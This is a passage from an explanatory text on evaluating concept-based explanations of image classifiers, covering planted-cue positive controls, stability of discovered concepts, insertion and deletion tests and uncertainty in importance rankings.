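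Planting a cue in different fractions of the training data provides a series of positive controls. Rane and colleagues inserted their artificial microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. By their method, the lens's share of the importance in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. An analyst can use such a series to see which score corresponds to which degree of reliance. The network that never saw the lens is the null control.

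Some suspected cues can't be edited, such as a person's employment status in a brain scan. In a network that predicts age from such scans, a linear probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time as the most important concepts after age. Rane and colleagues tested whether the prediction still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other concepts. They found a small dependence on reaction time, but no significant dependence on employment status or sex. This kind of test is still observational, but it can considerably shorten a list of suspected cues.

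### Ranking discovered concepts

When an algorithm proposes 25 concepts for a class, it makes sense to check whether it would find them again before ranking them by importance. The rank of a concept that appears in only one subset of the images means little. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets and measured how much the directions changed. For ResNet50, the instability was 0.38 for principal component analysis, 0.14 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.08 for clustering.

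If only a linear step follows the layer, the analyst can rank the concepts by their contributions to the logit. Fel and colleagues argue that directional derivatives become noisier in layers further from the output, so methods that make larger changes, such as Sobol indices, suit those layers better.

Insertion and deletion curves can then test the ranking. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method that uses language to guide the search for concepts in photographs of the retina. Without this guidance, accuracy stayed at 1.000 and the insertion score fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The small classifier suggests a possible reason. Keeping only A preserves 90% of the correct answers for class 1, but so does removing only A. A set that includes A and misses B would therefore do well at insertion and badly at deletion.

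In a further test, Fel and colleagues remove random groups of concepts, regardless of rank, and calculate the correlation between the network's output and the importance of the removed concepts. This can reveal importance scores that rank the top concepts correctly but have the wrong relative sizes.

Comparisons between methods are fair only if each method uses the same number of concepts. In *FACE*, insertion and deletion scores on ordinary photographs improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off, so a method with 25 concepts could beat one with 5 just because it has more concepts. The same number of random directions can serve as the null control.

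People should also check whether the top concepts are visible in the images whose predictions they are supposed to explain. Aysel and colleagues score this as the share of the highest-ranked concepts that annotators marked as present in the image. Discovered concepts have no such annotations, so someone has to check a sample of images by eye.

A ranking needs a margin of error. Repeating the extraction and scoring on several subsets gives a range of ranks for each concept. In the small classifier, A and B have identical scores, so the correct result is a tie, and only sampling noise would rank one above the other.
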